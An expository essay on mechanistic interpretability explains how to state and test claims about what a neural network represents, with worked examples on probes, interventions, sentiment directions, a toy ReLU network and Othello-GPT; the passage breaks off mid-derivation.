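# Content, format and location: how to state and test a claim about what a neural network represents

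## What it means to say that a network represents something

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers study the numbers a network computes between input and output, and often report findings in the form "the network represents X", where X may be the position of the pieces on a game board, a date, or whether a sentence is true.

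The word "represents" has a loose use and a strict one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning papers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of numbers in a network. Philosophers mean an internal state whose function is to encode information about something else, and which guides the system's behaviour by doing so. Every layer of every network contains representations in the loose sense, so only a claim in the strict sense can be false and needs testing. To state a strict claim, a researcher has to say which variable the network represents (the content), how its values are laid out among the network's internal numbers (the format), and where in the network to find them (the location).

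### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. Suppose one of them is given "The keys to the old cabinet" and has to predict the next word. The next word can be "are" but not "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so relying on it would lead to the wrong verb. To get such sentences right in general, the network needs some internal trace of whether the subject is singular or plural.

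The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word here makes one token, "keys" is at token position 2 and "cabinet" at token position 6. For each token, the network looks up a learned list of numbers, the embedding. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, does not by itself account for word order. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a design in which the network therefore adds a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position.

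An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one place while it processes one input. Researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The activation at "cabinet" after the fifth layer is a different point when the sentence begins "The keys" than when it begins "The key".

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. At "cabinet", this vector starts as little more than the word's embedding, and later layers add what they have computed about the context. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard layer as a group of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron).

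Attention heads move information between token positions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the calculation. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i.$$

The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$W_{proj} \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) v_j .$$

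The product $q_i^{\top} k_j$ scores how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and $d'$ is the dimension of those two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back into the residual stream. In the example, a head at "cabinet" might give most of its weight to "keys" and so bring over the information that the subject is plural.

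GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 attention heads in each layer, and people can describe what some heads do. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports heads that move an item to the next in its sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters.

The MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the residual stream. Researchers usually call the numbers in the middle of that calculation "neurons". At "cabinet", an MLP might combine the information that the subject is plural with the information that a verb should come next, and so raise the score of "are".

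Some information reaches a position only after a particular layer. The philosopher Levinstein gives the example of a text in which "Dr. Hilty" appears once and "Dr." appears again later. A model can predict "Hilty" after the second "Dr." in two steps. First, a head in the first layer records, at the position of "Hilty", that the preceding word was "Dr." Then a head in the second layer, operating at the later "Dr.", uses this information to locate "Hilty" and copy it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the first a previous token head and the second an induction head. Before the first layer has run, the activation at "Hilty" contains no information about the preceding word, so a one-layer model cannot use this method.

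Researchers have two basic tools for examining activations. One is a decoder, or probe, which is a function fitted to recover a variable from the activations. To build one for the subject's grammatical number, a researcher collects the activations at the last token of many phrases like "The keys to the old cabinet", labels each phrase singular or plural, fits a function that predicts the label, and tests it on phrases not used for fitting. A linear decoder can only compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

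The other tool is the intervention, a deliberate change to an activation during a run. The researcher runs the network on "The keys to the old cabinet", replaces the activation at "cabinet" with the one from "The key to the old cabinet", runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the prediction shifts from "are" to "is". Williams and colleagues list the common varieties as ablation, which removes something from the activation; patching, which puts in a piece from another run, as in this example; and steering, which adds a chosen vector.

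### Vehicle, content, format and location

Two thermometers hang outside a kitchen window. One shows the numeral 23 on a display. The other has a column of coloured alcohol 23 centimetres high, on a scale where each centimetre means one degree. Both have the same content, the air temperature, and both currently give it the same value. The vehicle, the thing that carries the content, is a set of lit segments in the first and a quantity of liquid in the second. The formats also differ, because the display uses digits whose meaning depends on their place, while the column uses a height that rises with the temperature. The location is where one has to look, in this case the front of the instrument, outside this window.

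In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley uses the liquid thermometer to show how much depends on format. An instrument-maker could assign 0 °C to a height of 12 centimetres, 1 °C to 44 centimetres and 2 °C to 5 centimetres. Anyone with the conversion table could still recover every temperature exactly, so no information is lost. But a person without the table could no longer tell which of two days was warmer by comparing the heights. An ordinary thermometer allows that comparison because a greater height always corresponds to a higher temperature.

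Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, count a physical property as part of the vehicle only if the system that uses the vehicle is sensitive to that property. On a paper map, these properties are the printed shapes and colours, but not the type of paper. In a digital computer, they are the voltage ranges that stand for 0 and 1, but not the exact voltage within a range. By the same rule, the vehicle in a transformer may be only an activation's position along a single line through activation space, rather than the entire activation.

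Interpretability papers use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, collects examples from two well-known papers. One paper states that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also mentions neurons for "dog related features, including heads", which makes them parts of dogs. The post recommends asking separately what a network represents and how it does so. The "how" question includes whether single neurons or directions represent the content, and which layer they are in.

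It helps to split that second question again, because a representation's format need not match its physical layout. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, are an example. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out that neighbouring place cells do not stand for neighbouring spots. The spatial order appears in which cells tend to be active together. Maley describes the cells as if their layout in the brain matched the layout of the room, which is a mistake about location but does not undermine his point about format. Knowing only where the cells are would not reveal the map-like order, nor would knowing only the order show a researcher where to put an electrode.

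Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosophy of mind, and a good deal of it from Nicholas Shea, who was writing about content and vehicles in artificial neural networks by 2007. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) summarises the theory he published in 2018. On that theory, an internal state can get its content through learning or design if it plays a reliable part in the system's success. Its content depends on the downstream processes that use it as well as on what causes it. Philosophers still disagree about what fixes content, but on most of the accounts they take seriously, a vehicle that nothing uses is a poor candidate for having content.

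A representation's format explains what a system does easily. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani take an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Female baboons follow a social hierarchy that ranks families and the members within each family, and they adjust quickly when it changes. If a baboon's brain stored the hierarchy as a list of sentences, one for each pair of animals, it would have to rewrite many of them after a single promotion. If it stored the same content in something like a family tree, moving one animal would change all its relations at once. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani conclude that a format consists in the values the vehicles can take and the constraints those values place on one another, because these determine which transformations are available. Researchers usually describe format in neural networks geometrically, by asking whether the values of a variable lie along a line,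 in a plane or around a circle. This geometric description agrees with Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's only where later computation responds to the geometry.

### Several formats in one network

We have no reason to expect a language model to represent everything in the same way. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that these models contain several vehicles and several formats at once, much as a natural language has words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true, and other devices that mark a question or a command. He also distinguishes what a network stores in its weights, which stay fixed across inputs, from what its activations carry while it reads a particular text.

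Some of the vehicles on Mallory's list are purely nominal. For example, the number that a tokeniser assigns to "cabinet" identifies the token, but tokens with adjacent numbers need have nothing in common. Directions in activation space can have an analogue format, in which the order of the vehicle's states mirrors the order of the things represented. He also includes a less obvious candidate, the relations between activations. An attention head compares the vector at one token position with the vectors at others, so a relation that no single vector encodes can affect the head's output. He contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that compresses the text so far into one running vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

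Mallory uses "distance" loosely for the relation that attention compares. Each head multiplies the vectors by its own $W_q$ and $W_k$, so two heads in the same layer can respond to different relations between the same pair of activations. Because his argument rests on the architecture, it shows that transformers have an operation that can exploit such relations, but not whether a given head in a given model exploits the one a researcher has in mind. If a head does, the location in the claim must include both the head and the two positions it compares, since neither position holds the relation by itself.

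Maley holds that structural representation, in which relations among vehicles stand for relations among things, is the same as analogue representation. Mallory accepts part of Maley's mathematics but distinguishes the two, arguing that an ordered layout becomes structural representation only when some computation acts on the order. He describes this as a difference between medium and format. The medium has a dimension for every way the vehicle can vary, while the format includes only the dimensions that affect the operations that use the vehicle to represent, so it may have fewer.

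In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while each head's query, key and value have 64. Normalisation aside, the matrix that computes each of these discards any difference between two activations that lies in the other 704 dimensions. Another head or an MLP in a later layer may use that difference. So a plot in which the days of the week form a circle shows a property of the medium. The circle belongs to the format, in Mallory's sense, only if something downstream treats nearby points on it differently from distant ones. This seems right, but it means that plotting alone can't establish whether the circle is part of the format.

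### Four kinds of evidence from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have been claiming that "this activity represents that feature" for far longer than interpretability researchers have. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, by Pohl, Walker and colleagues, sorts the evidence for such claims into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Its opening example is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that supposedly represents faces. The region's activity is sensitive to faces if it carries information about whether a face is present. Early brain-imaging work found more activity there when people saw a face than when they saw, for example, a house. The activity is specific to faces if little else makes it vary. It is invariant if it is the same whether the face appears from the front or from the side. It is functional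 if the rest of the brain uses the information.

The first three have exact definitions in terms of information theory. Let $s$ be the feature of interest, $r$ the neural response and $n$ some other feature. The entropy $H(s)$ measures the uncertainty about $s$, and the mutual information $I(s;r)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once $r$ is known. A vertical bar means "given". Then

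$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

Pohl and colleagues illustrate these with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and the response has four equally likely states, two of which occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. The response then fully predicts ripeness, so its sensitivity is 1. Its specificity is one half, because only one of its two bits concerns ripeness. If the other bit is random noise, the response is perfectly invariant to the colour of the apple's packaging, but if the packaging colour determines that bit, the invariance is 0.

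All these figures depend on which other features the researcher thought to include. Suppose that, in the variety under study, red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. A response that tracks only colour will look like a representation of ripeness. The researcher can test for this by using apples that can be ripe while green and checking whether the response still carries information about ripeness when colour is held fixed.

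The definitions carry over to transformers with some adjustment. A whole residual-stream vector has very low specificity to the subject's grammatical number, because it also varies with the current word, its position, the topic and other things. That is one reason to name a direction or a subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) as the vehicle. Activations are also continuous, and Pohl and colleagues warn that there is no simple general measure of a continuous quantity's total variability, so specificity is hard to score exactly. Sensitivity is easier to estimate, from how well a decoder performs, but the estimate is only a lower bound because a decoder may fail if it is too simple or was trained on too few examples.

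Functionality is causal, so correlation can't establish it. In the apple example, activity might spill over from the area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, and a decoder would succeed there too. Interventions provide better evidence. When experimenters stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion, the monkey's reports of the motion it saw shifted towards that direction. In interpretability, findings of the first three kinds support a formation claim, that a variable can be read from an activation in the stated format, while a use claim is a claim of functionality.

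### When a claim leaves something out

Suppose a paper reports that a model "tracks the subject" at the word "cabinet", cites a linear decoder as evidence, and doesn't specify the content any further. The decoder may have learned whether the subject is plural, or only whether it ends in "s". Phrases such as "The children of the old teacher" can distinguish the two, because "children" is plural but doesn't end in "s". Researchers are unlikely to think of testing such phrases until the claim names the variable and its possible values.

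If the claim doesn't specify a format, it can hardly be false. The words of the phrase already determine the subject's grammatical number, so any activations that distinguish different phrases contain that information in some form, and a powerful enough decoder with enough examples can recover it. Pohl and colleagues describe the same situation in vision, where sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas. Later areas cannot add to that information, since processing can only preserve or lose it, but their responses are more specific to the category and less dependent on details such as the object's orientation.

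If a claim leaves out the location, a trivial result can look like a discovery. A decoder can detect that the subject is plural at token position 2 before the first layer has run, because the embedding there is that of the word "keys". Decoding the same information at position 6 would mean that the network had carried it across four tokens, past a singular noun, to the position where it predicts the verb.

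## Writing the claim so that it can be false

### Why "some features are linear" cannot fail

The best-known claim about format in interpretability is the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong version, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, and a weak version, that some features do.

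If the strong version covers every feature, one counterexample refutes it, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the strong version as covering "all or the vast majority of features". A handful of exceptions doesn't refute that claim, because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

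No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it only makes a claim about "some" concepts. If a researcher shows that the days of the week lie on a circle, a defender can reply that the claim never included them. Evidence from one case also doesn't carry over to another. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender" in language models. One asked whether a fixed vector turns masculine nouns such as "king" into feminine ones such as "queen", and the other looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a linear direction in the first case is not evidence that one exists in the second.

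This matters because many papers cite the hypothesis as their reason for using linear tools. The theoretical results that Lee and colleagues review apply only to a network's final layer, so they do not justify fitting a linear decoder at a middle layer, where experiments tend to find the clearest linear encodings.

Whether a claim holds also depends on the dataset. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reached 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") using only addition and subtraction. On a larger test, the same vectors and arithmetic scored below 30%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not well defined. The answer depends on the model $M$, the location $l$, the feature $f$ and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and a hypothesis has to specify all four before an experiment can refute it.

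### The claim form

A researcher should add three more items to those four: the format, the error she will accept, and whether the claim concerns formation or use. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation claims, which are about the step from the input to the activation, from use claims, which are about the step from the activation to the output.

A formation claim then takes this form:

> In *model*, over *input distribution*, a *linear or other* decoder recovers *variable*, which can take *values*, from the activation at *layer, token position and component*, with a *score* of at least *threshold*.

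A use claim adds a second sentence:

> Over the same inputs, *intervention* on that encoding changes *output measure* the way a change in the variable would, in at least *share* of runs.

The claim specifies the format by naming the kind of decoder, because a variable that a linear decoder can recover is laid out differently from one that needs a nonlinear decoder.

The input distribution is the part of a claim that authors most easily omit, but whether the claim is true can depend on it. In the experiments in *Context Is King* (2026), a rule stated in the prompt determined whether the activations for a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree. The claim "The model represents the days of the week as a circle" may therefore hold for ordinary text and fail for prompts that impose another order.

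The threshold has to be set before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a preset numerical threshold has failed in a specific way, but that without a threshold its author can quietly weaken the claim. For example, a researcher who hoped for 95% accuracy and found 70% can write that the variable is "partially encoded".

### Lee and colleagues' definition

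Lee and colleagues write most of this form in symbols in the fourth definition of their survey. They fix a model $M$, a location $l$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs. They describe the feature by a set of values, a rule that labels each input, a loss and a tolerance.

For phrases like "The keys to the old cabinet", the set of possible values $\mathcal{Y}_f$ contains singular and plural. The rule $y_f$ gives each phrase its correct value, which is "plural" for this one. The loss $\ell_f$ measures how wrong a decoder's answer is, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest average loss that the researcher will accept. With this loss, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means an accuracy of at least 95%.

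Write $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation at $l$ when $M$ processes input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The feature is linearly represented at $l$ in $M$ over $\mathcal{D}$ if and only if

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there exist". A table of weights $W$ and a list of constants $b$ make up a linear decoder. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The condition holds if some linear decoder has an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Because the average is over the whole distribution, success on the phrases used to fit the decoder does not show that the condition holds. A linear decoder can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when there are fewer phrases than dimensions, as with 500 phrases and the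 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

The second half covers whether the model uses the encoding. Given an encoding that meets the first condition, the researcher specifies an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$, a rule for altering the activation, and runs the later layers on the altered activation, $\mathcal{I}_f(\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x))$. The model uses the encoding if, for inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, its output shifts to match the feature's new value. For example, if $\mathcal{I}_f$ changes "plural" to "singular", the model should prefer "is" to "are".

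This is much better than "some features", but both halves need care. The first half doesn't require the decoder to do better than a constant guess. If nine phrases in ten have a singular subject, a decoder with $W = 0$ that always answers "singular" is wrong 10% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every activation in the network would then count as representing grammatical number. So $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than the error of the best constant answer.

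The second half doesn't set how often the intervention must work, so one that changes the verb in 5% of phrases could pass, as could one that changes it in 95%. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for falsifiable claims about a model's internal faults to have predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. The use sentence in the form above includes a minimum share of runs to provide such a criterion.

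### Rewriting "the model represents sentiment"

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a single direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They wrote template film reviews with either two positive words or two negative ones, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and collected the activations at the adjective. They then used five methods to find a direction. The simplest subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The five directions were similar but not identical.

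"The model represents sentiment" would be a natural summary of their work, and it leaves almost every slot empty. One of their experiments supports a formation claim like this:

> In GPT-2 small, a threshold on the direction in the first-layer residual stream classifies tokens of web text as positive or negative with at least 85% accuracy, among tokens in the top or bottom 0.1% along that direction. The correct label for each token is GPT-4's judgement of it in context.

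The 85% threshold is an example. Tigges and colleagues got 89% with the direction from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and 78% with the direction from a clustering method that used no labels. The claim therefore passes only for the logistic regression direction. It also covers a very small part of the text. Most tokens lie between the two extremes, where GPT-4 labeled most words neutral, and the accuracy figure doesn't apply to them.

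To test the use claim, they gave a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, 460 pairs of short phrases from a collection of real film reviews, keeping only phrases that the model already classified correctly. In one layer, they replaced the activation's value along the sentiment direction with the value from the other phrase in the pair, and checked whether the model's answer switched between "Positive" and "Negative". The answer switched in 53.5% of cases with the best direction and in 0.6% with a random direction. On the template reviews, the same method switched every answer.

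Whether these results confirm that the model "represents sentiment" depends on exactly what was claimed. The direction plainly affects the answer, since 53.5% is far above 0.6%. But the claim that changing this one direction reverses the model's judgement in at least 90% of cases is true for the templates but false for the real reviews.

Each of these figures is the best result over all the layers that Tigges and colleagues tried. A stricter test of the location would choose the layer first and then measure it on new phrases. Tigges and colleagues warn more generally that small datasets combined with many settings and metrics make it easy to game one's own measures.

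Token position also matters. In Pythia-2.8b, removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy on a two-choice task from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy by 18 points. A claim that sentiment is represented only at words such as "incredible" would miss a good part of what the model relies on.

### A network small enough to check by hand

In a trained language model, it's hard to tell whether a surprising score comes from the network or from how the researcher filled in the form. A toy network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, removes that doubt. The inputs are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Layer 1 holds the pair $(a, b)$. Layer 2 has two units, $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

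| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

The score will be $R^2$, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use to say how well a decoder recovers a feature. If $f$ is the true value and $\hat f$ the decoder's answer,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat f)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

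Here $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the feature, which is 1 for $a$, $b$ and $ab$. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder scores 0 if it always outputs the feature's mean.

Consider the claim that layer 1 encodes the product $ab$ linearly, with $R^2$ of at least 0.9. A linear decoder there computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. Averaged over the four cases, the product of any two different items among $ab$, $a$, $b$ and the constant 1 is zero, so the cross terms vanish and the average squared error is

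$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ab - w_1a - w_2b - c)^2\big] = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2 .$$

The error is smallest when all three of the decoder's numbers are zero, which makes its output the same for every input. The best linear $R^2$ is therefore 0, and the claim is false.

Changing one slot of the claim can make it true. If the location is layer 2, the sum $u + v$ is 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so $ab = u + v - 1$ exactly and $R^2$ is 1. If the content is the variable $a$ instead of the product, the claim is true at layer 1, because $a$ is the first number there. If the format allows a decoder that multiplies, the product is available at layer 1. A gap in the dataset can also reverse the verdict. If the dataset contains no case in which both inputs are −1, then $ab = a + b - 1$ in the three remaining cases, and a linear decoder at layer 1 is perfect.

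The variable $a$, by contrast, cannot be fully recovered from layer 2. The layer holds $(0, 0)$ both for $a = +1, b = -1$ and for $a = -1, b = +1$, so in half of all cases a decoder cannot determine $a$. Its best answer in those cases is 0, with a squared error of 1. The average error over all four cases is then 0.5, so no decoder can achieve an $R^2$ above 0.5. The linear decoder $(u - v)/2$ reaches this limit.

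The model slot matters just as much. If the second unit is changed to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, which flips the sign of one weight, then $u + v - 1$ equals $a$ instead of $ab$, and the $R^2$ for the product drops to 0.5.

The researcher must also name the score. At layer 1, a linear decoder with a threshold, which answers +1 if $a + b - 1$ is positive and −1 otherwise, gets $ab$ right in three of the four cases. One paper could report 75% accuracy, against 50% for a constant guess, and another could report an $R^2$ of zero, and both would be correct about the same activations. A threshold also gets $a$ right in three of the four cases at layer 2, so accuracy doesn't show that a better decoder could recover $ab$ perfectly at layer 1 while no decoder could recover $a$ perfectly at layer 2.

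In this network, a formation claim can also be true while the use claim about the same encoding is false. Suppose the network's output is $u + v - 1$. Layer 2 encodes $a + b$ linearly with an $R^2$ of 1, because $u - v = a + b$. But the output depends only on $u + v$, so changing $u - v$ while holding $u + v$ fixed does not change the output.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which only the features' frequencies change. Two independent features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a network stores them in a single number, the first minus the second. A ReLU recovers the first feature except when both are 1 and cancel out. Its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05 and 0.57 when $p$ is 0.3. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.5 in both cases. If the tolerance requires an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, the same network passes only when the features are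 rare.

### How much a claim asserts

Claims about formation and claims about use are two broad kinds. Shi and colleagues divide claims about features more finely, into six levels that need different evidence.

| Level | Name | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Representation | Some decoder predicts the variable better than a stated predictor that ignores the activation. |
| L2 | Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the variable within a stated tolerance. |
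| L3 | Identification | A method recovers the feature directions themselves from activations, apart from their order, sign and scale. |
| L4 | Functional substitution | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation. |
| L5 | Causal deployment | Removing or changing the feature alters behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
| L6 | Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions, inside the network and at its output, that played no part in fitting it. |

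Lee and colleagues' formation claim is an L2 claim with linear decoders, and their use claim is closest to L5. The name of L1 can mislead, because "representation" there means only that the activation carries some information. The variable $a$ at layer 2 of the toy network meets L1, since an $R^2$ of 0.5 beats a constant guess, but it fails L2 at any tolerance stricter than 0.5.

L3 is harder than it looks because more than one set of directions can describe the same activations. Layer 1 of the toy network holds $a$ along one axis and $b$ along the other, but its activations are also a sum of two diagonal directions, one scaled by $(a+b)/2$ and the other by $(a-b)/2$. Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly, so choosing between them requires an assumption beyond good reconstruction. If the features must be independent, the diagonal description fails, because $a - b$ is always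 zero when $a + b$ isn't.

Because the output is $u + v - 1$, L4 can hold without L6. Suppose someone believes that layer 2 stores only the product, and replaces both units with $(ab+1)/2$. The units now hold $(1, 1)$ when the inputs agree and $(0, 0)$ when they differ. Their sum is unchanged, and so is the output in all four cases. But if the first unit is switched off when both inputs are +1, the real network's output falls from 1 to −1, while the substitute's falls only to 0. A prediction based on the substitute would therefore be wrong. L5 still holds for the product, since adding 2 to the first unit when the inputs differ changes the output from −1 to +1. Shi and colleagues stress that meeting one level does not always imply meeting those below it.

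Authors often signal the level of a claim through their choice of verb, sometimes unintentionally. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, a paper fits a decoder and then says that the model "encodes" a variable, when the experiment shows only that the variable "is decodable from" the model.

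The proportion is rough because language models did the annotation, and their agreement on the strength of a claim's wording fell short of the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. The result also depends on reading "encodes" and "represents" in a demanding sense, though many authors use them loosely. Still, a reader can't tell which sense an author meant unless the author states the level of the claim.

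### Narrow claims and general ones

Claims this precise can seem too narrow to be useful. People want to know how language models represent sentiment, and a result about 460 pairs of phrases in one layer of Pythia-1.4b seems to fall well short of that. Lee and colleagues recognise this difficulty. Researchers could test endless features, and new models keep replacing the ones already studied.

But leaving the tested models and inputs out of a sentence such as "the model represents sentiment" does not extend the evidence to others. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that separates an existence proof, which shows that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time, from a claim that the behaviour would recur. It treats attributing a capacity or trait to a model as an implicit general claim. By that standard, the sentence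 about sentiment is already general and needs evidence from more than one tuple.

Researchers can get that evidence by keeping most slots fixed and varying one. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) tested whether models encode the positions of stars and constellations in the night sky. The prompts named an object and asked what was near it, without giving coordinates. A linear decoder estimated the object's position from the few directions along which the activations varied most. In six of seven models, the best $R^2$ on objects left out of the fitting was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the seventh scored lower. This is good evidence that the encoding is common among large models given such prompts, but it doesn't show that the same models encode star positions when the text is about something else.

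A general claim can also state when an encoding will appear. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who tested whether a linear function could turn a model's activation for one member of a pair, such as a country, into its activation for the other, such as the country's capital. This tended to work for relations whose pairs often appear together in the training data, and to fail for those whose pairs appear together less often, such as a company and its chief executive. Anyone can test the claim on a new relation by counting how often its pairs appear together, predicting whether a linear function will fit, and then fitting one.

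## Content: choosing the variable

Fitting a decoder requires a label for every input, so a researcher has to choose a variable first. Often the first variable she thinks of is only one of several that would give the same readings. To choose among them, she lists the candidates, specifies the values each can take, builds inputs on which their values differ, and compares how well each accounts for the activations on those inputs.

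### Rivals and their values

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models encode the factors people consider when they assign blame. Social psychology theories identify five: whether the agent intended the action, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Many stories of wrongdoing have several of these at once, so a decoder fitted to detect whether the agent could have foreseen the outcome might score well by detecting intention instead.

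In one story by Yu and colleagues, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under his command both know about the workers, but the platoon leader picks that building anyway. The model then has to say how responsible one of the three men is. Only the man named in the question changes, so a decoder can't infer the label from the story's topic. The general acted freely but didn't know about the workers, while the soldier knew but acted under orders, so the two variables, freedom and knowledge, take opposite values for these two men. Yu and colleagues built their stories from 11 templates of eight types, and tested each decoder on a type they hadn't used to fit it.

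They gave each variable two values and used a separate label for cases in which it was unspecified or didn't apply. Other variables need values with an order (how positive a review is), a cycle (the days of the week) or a structure (the state of every square on a board). The wrong set of values can hide an encoding. Suppose a network places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, and a researcher numbers them from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday). The best linear decoder of those numbers reaches an $R^2$ of only about 0.66, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six units away on her scale. If she instead labels each day with a pair of coordinates on a circle, the $R^2$ is 1.

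### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of a wrongly chosen variable comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was lists of moves, not board positions. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

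To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues fitted decoders that labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear decoders mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they mislabelled on an untrained network. A nonlinear decoder with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board at all, the representation had no simple linear form.

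In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the variable, labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

| Decoder | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
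| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same rise for the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

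A little algebra shows why the first labels needed a nonlinear decoder. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then the colour of the disc is

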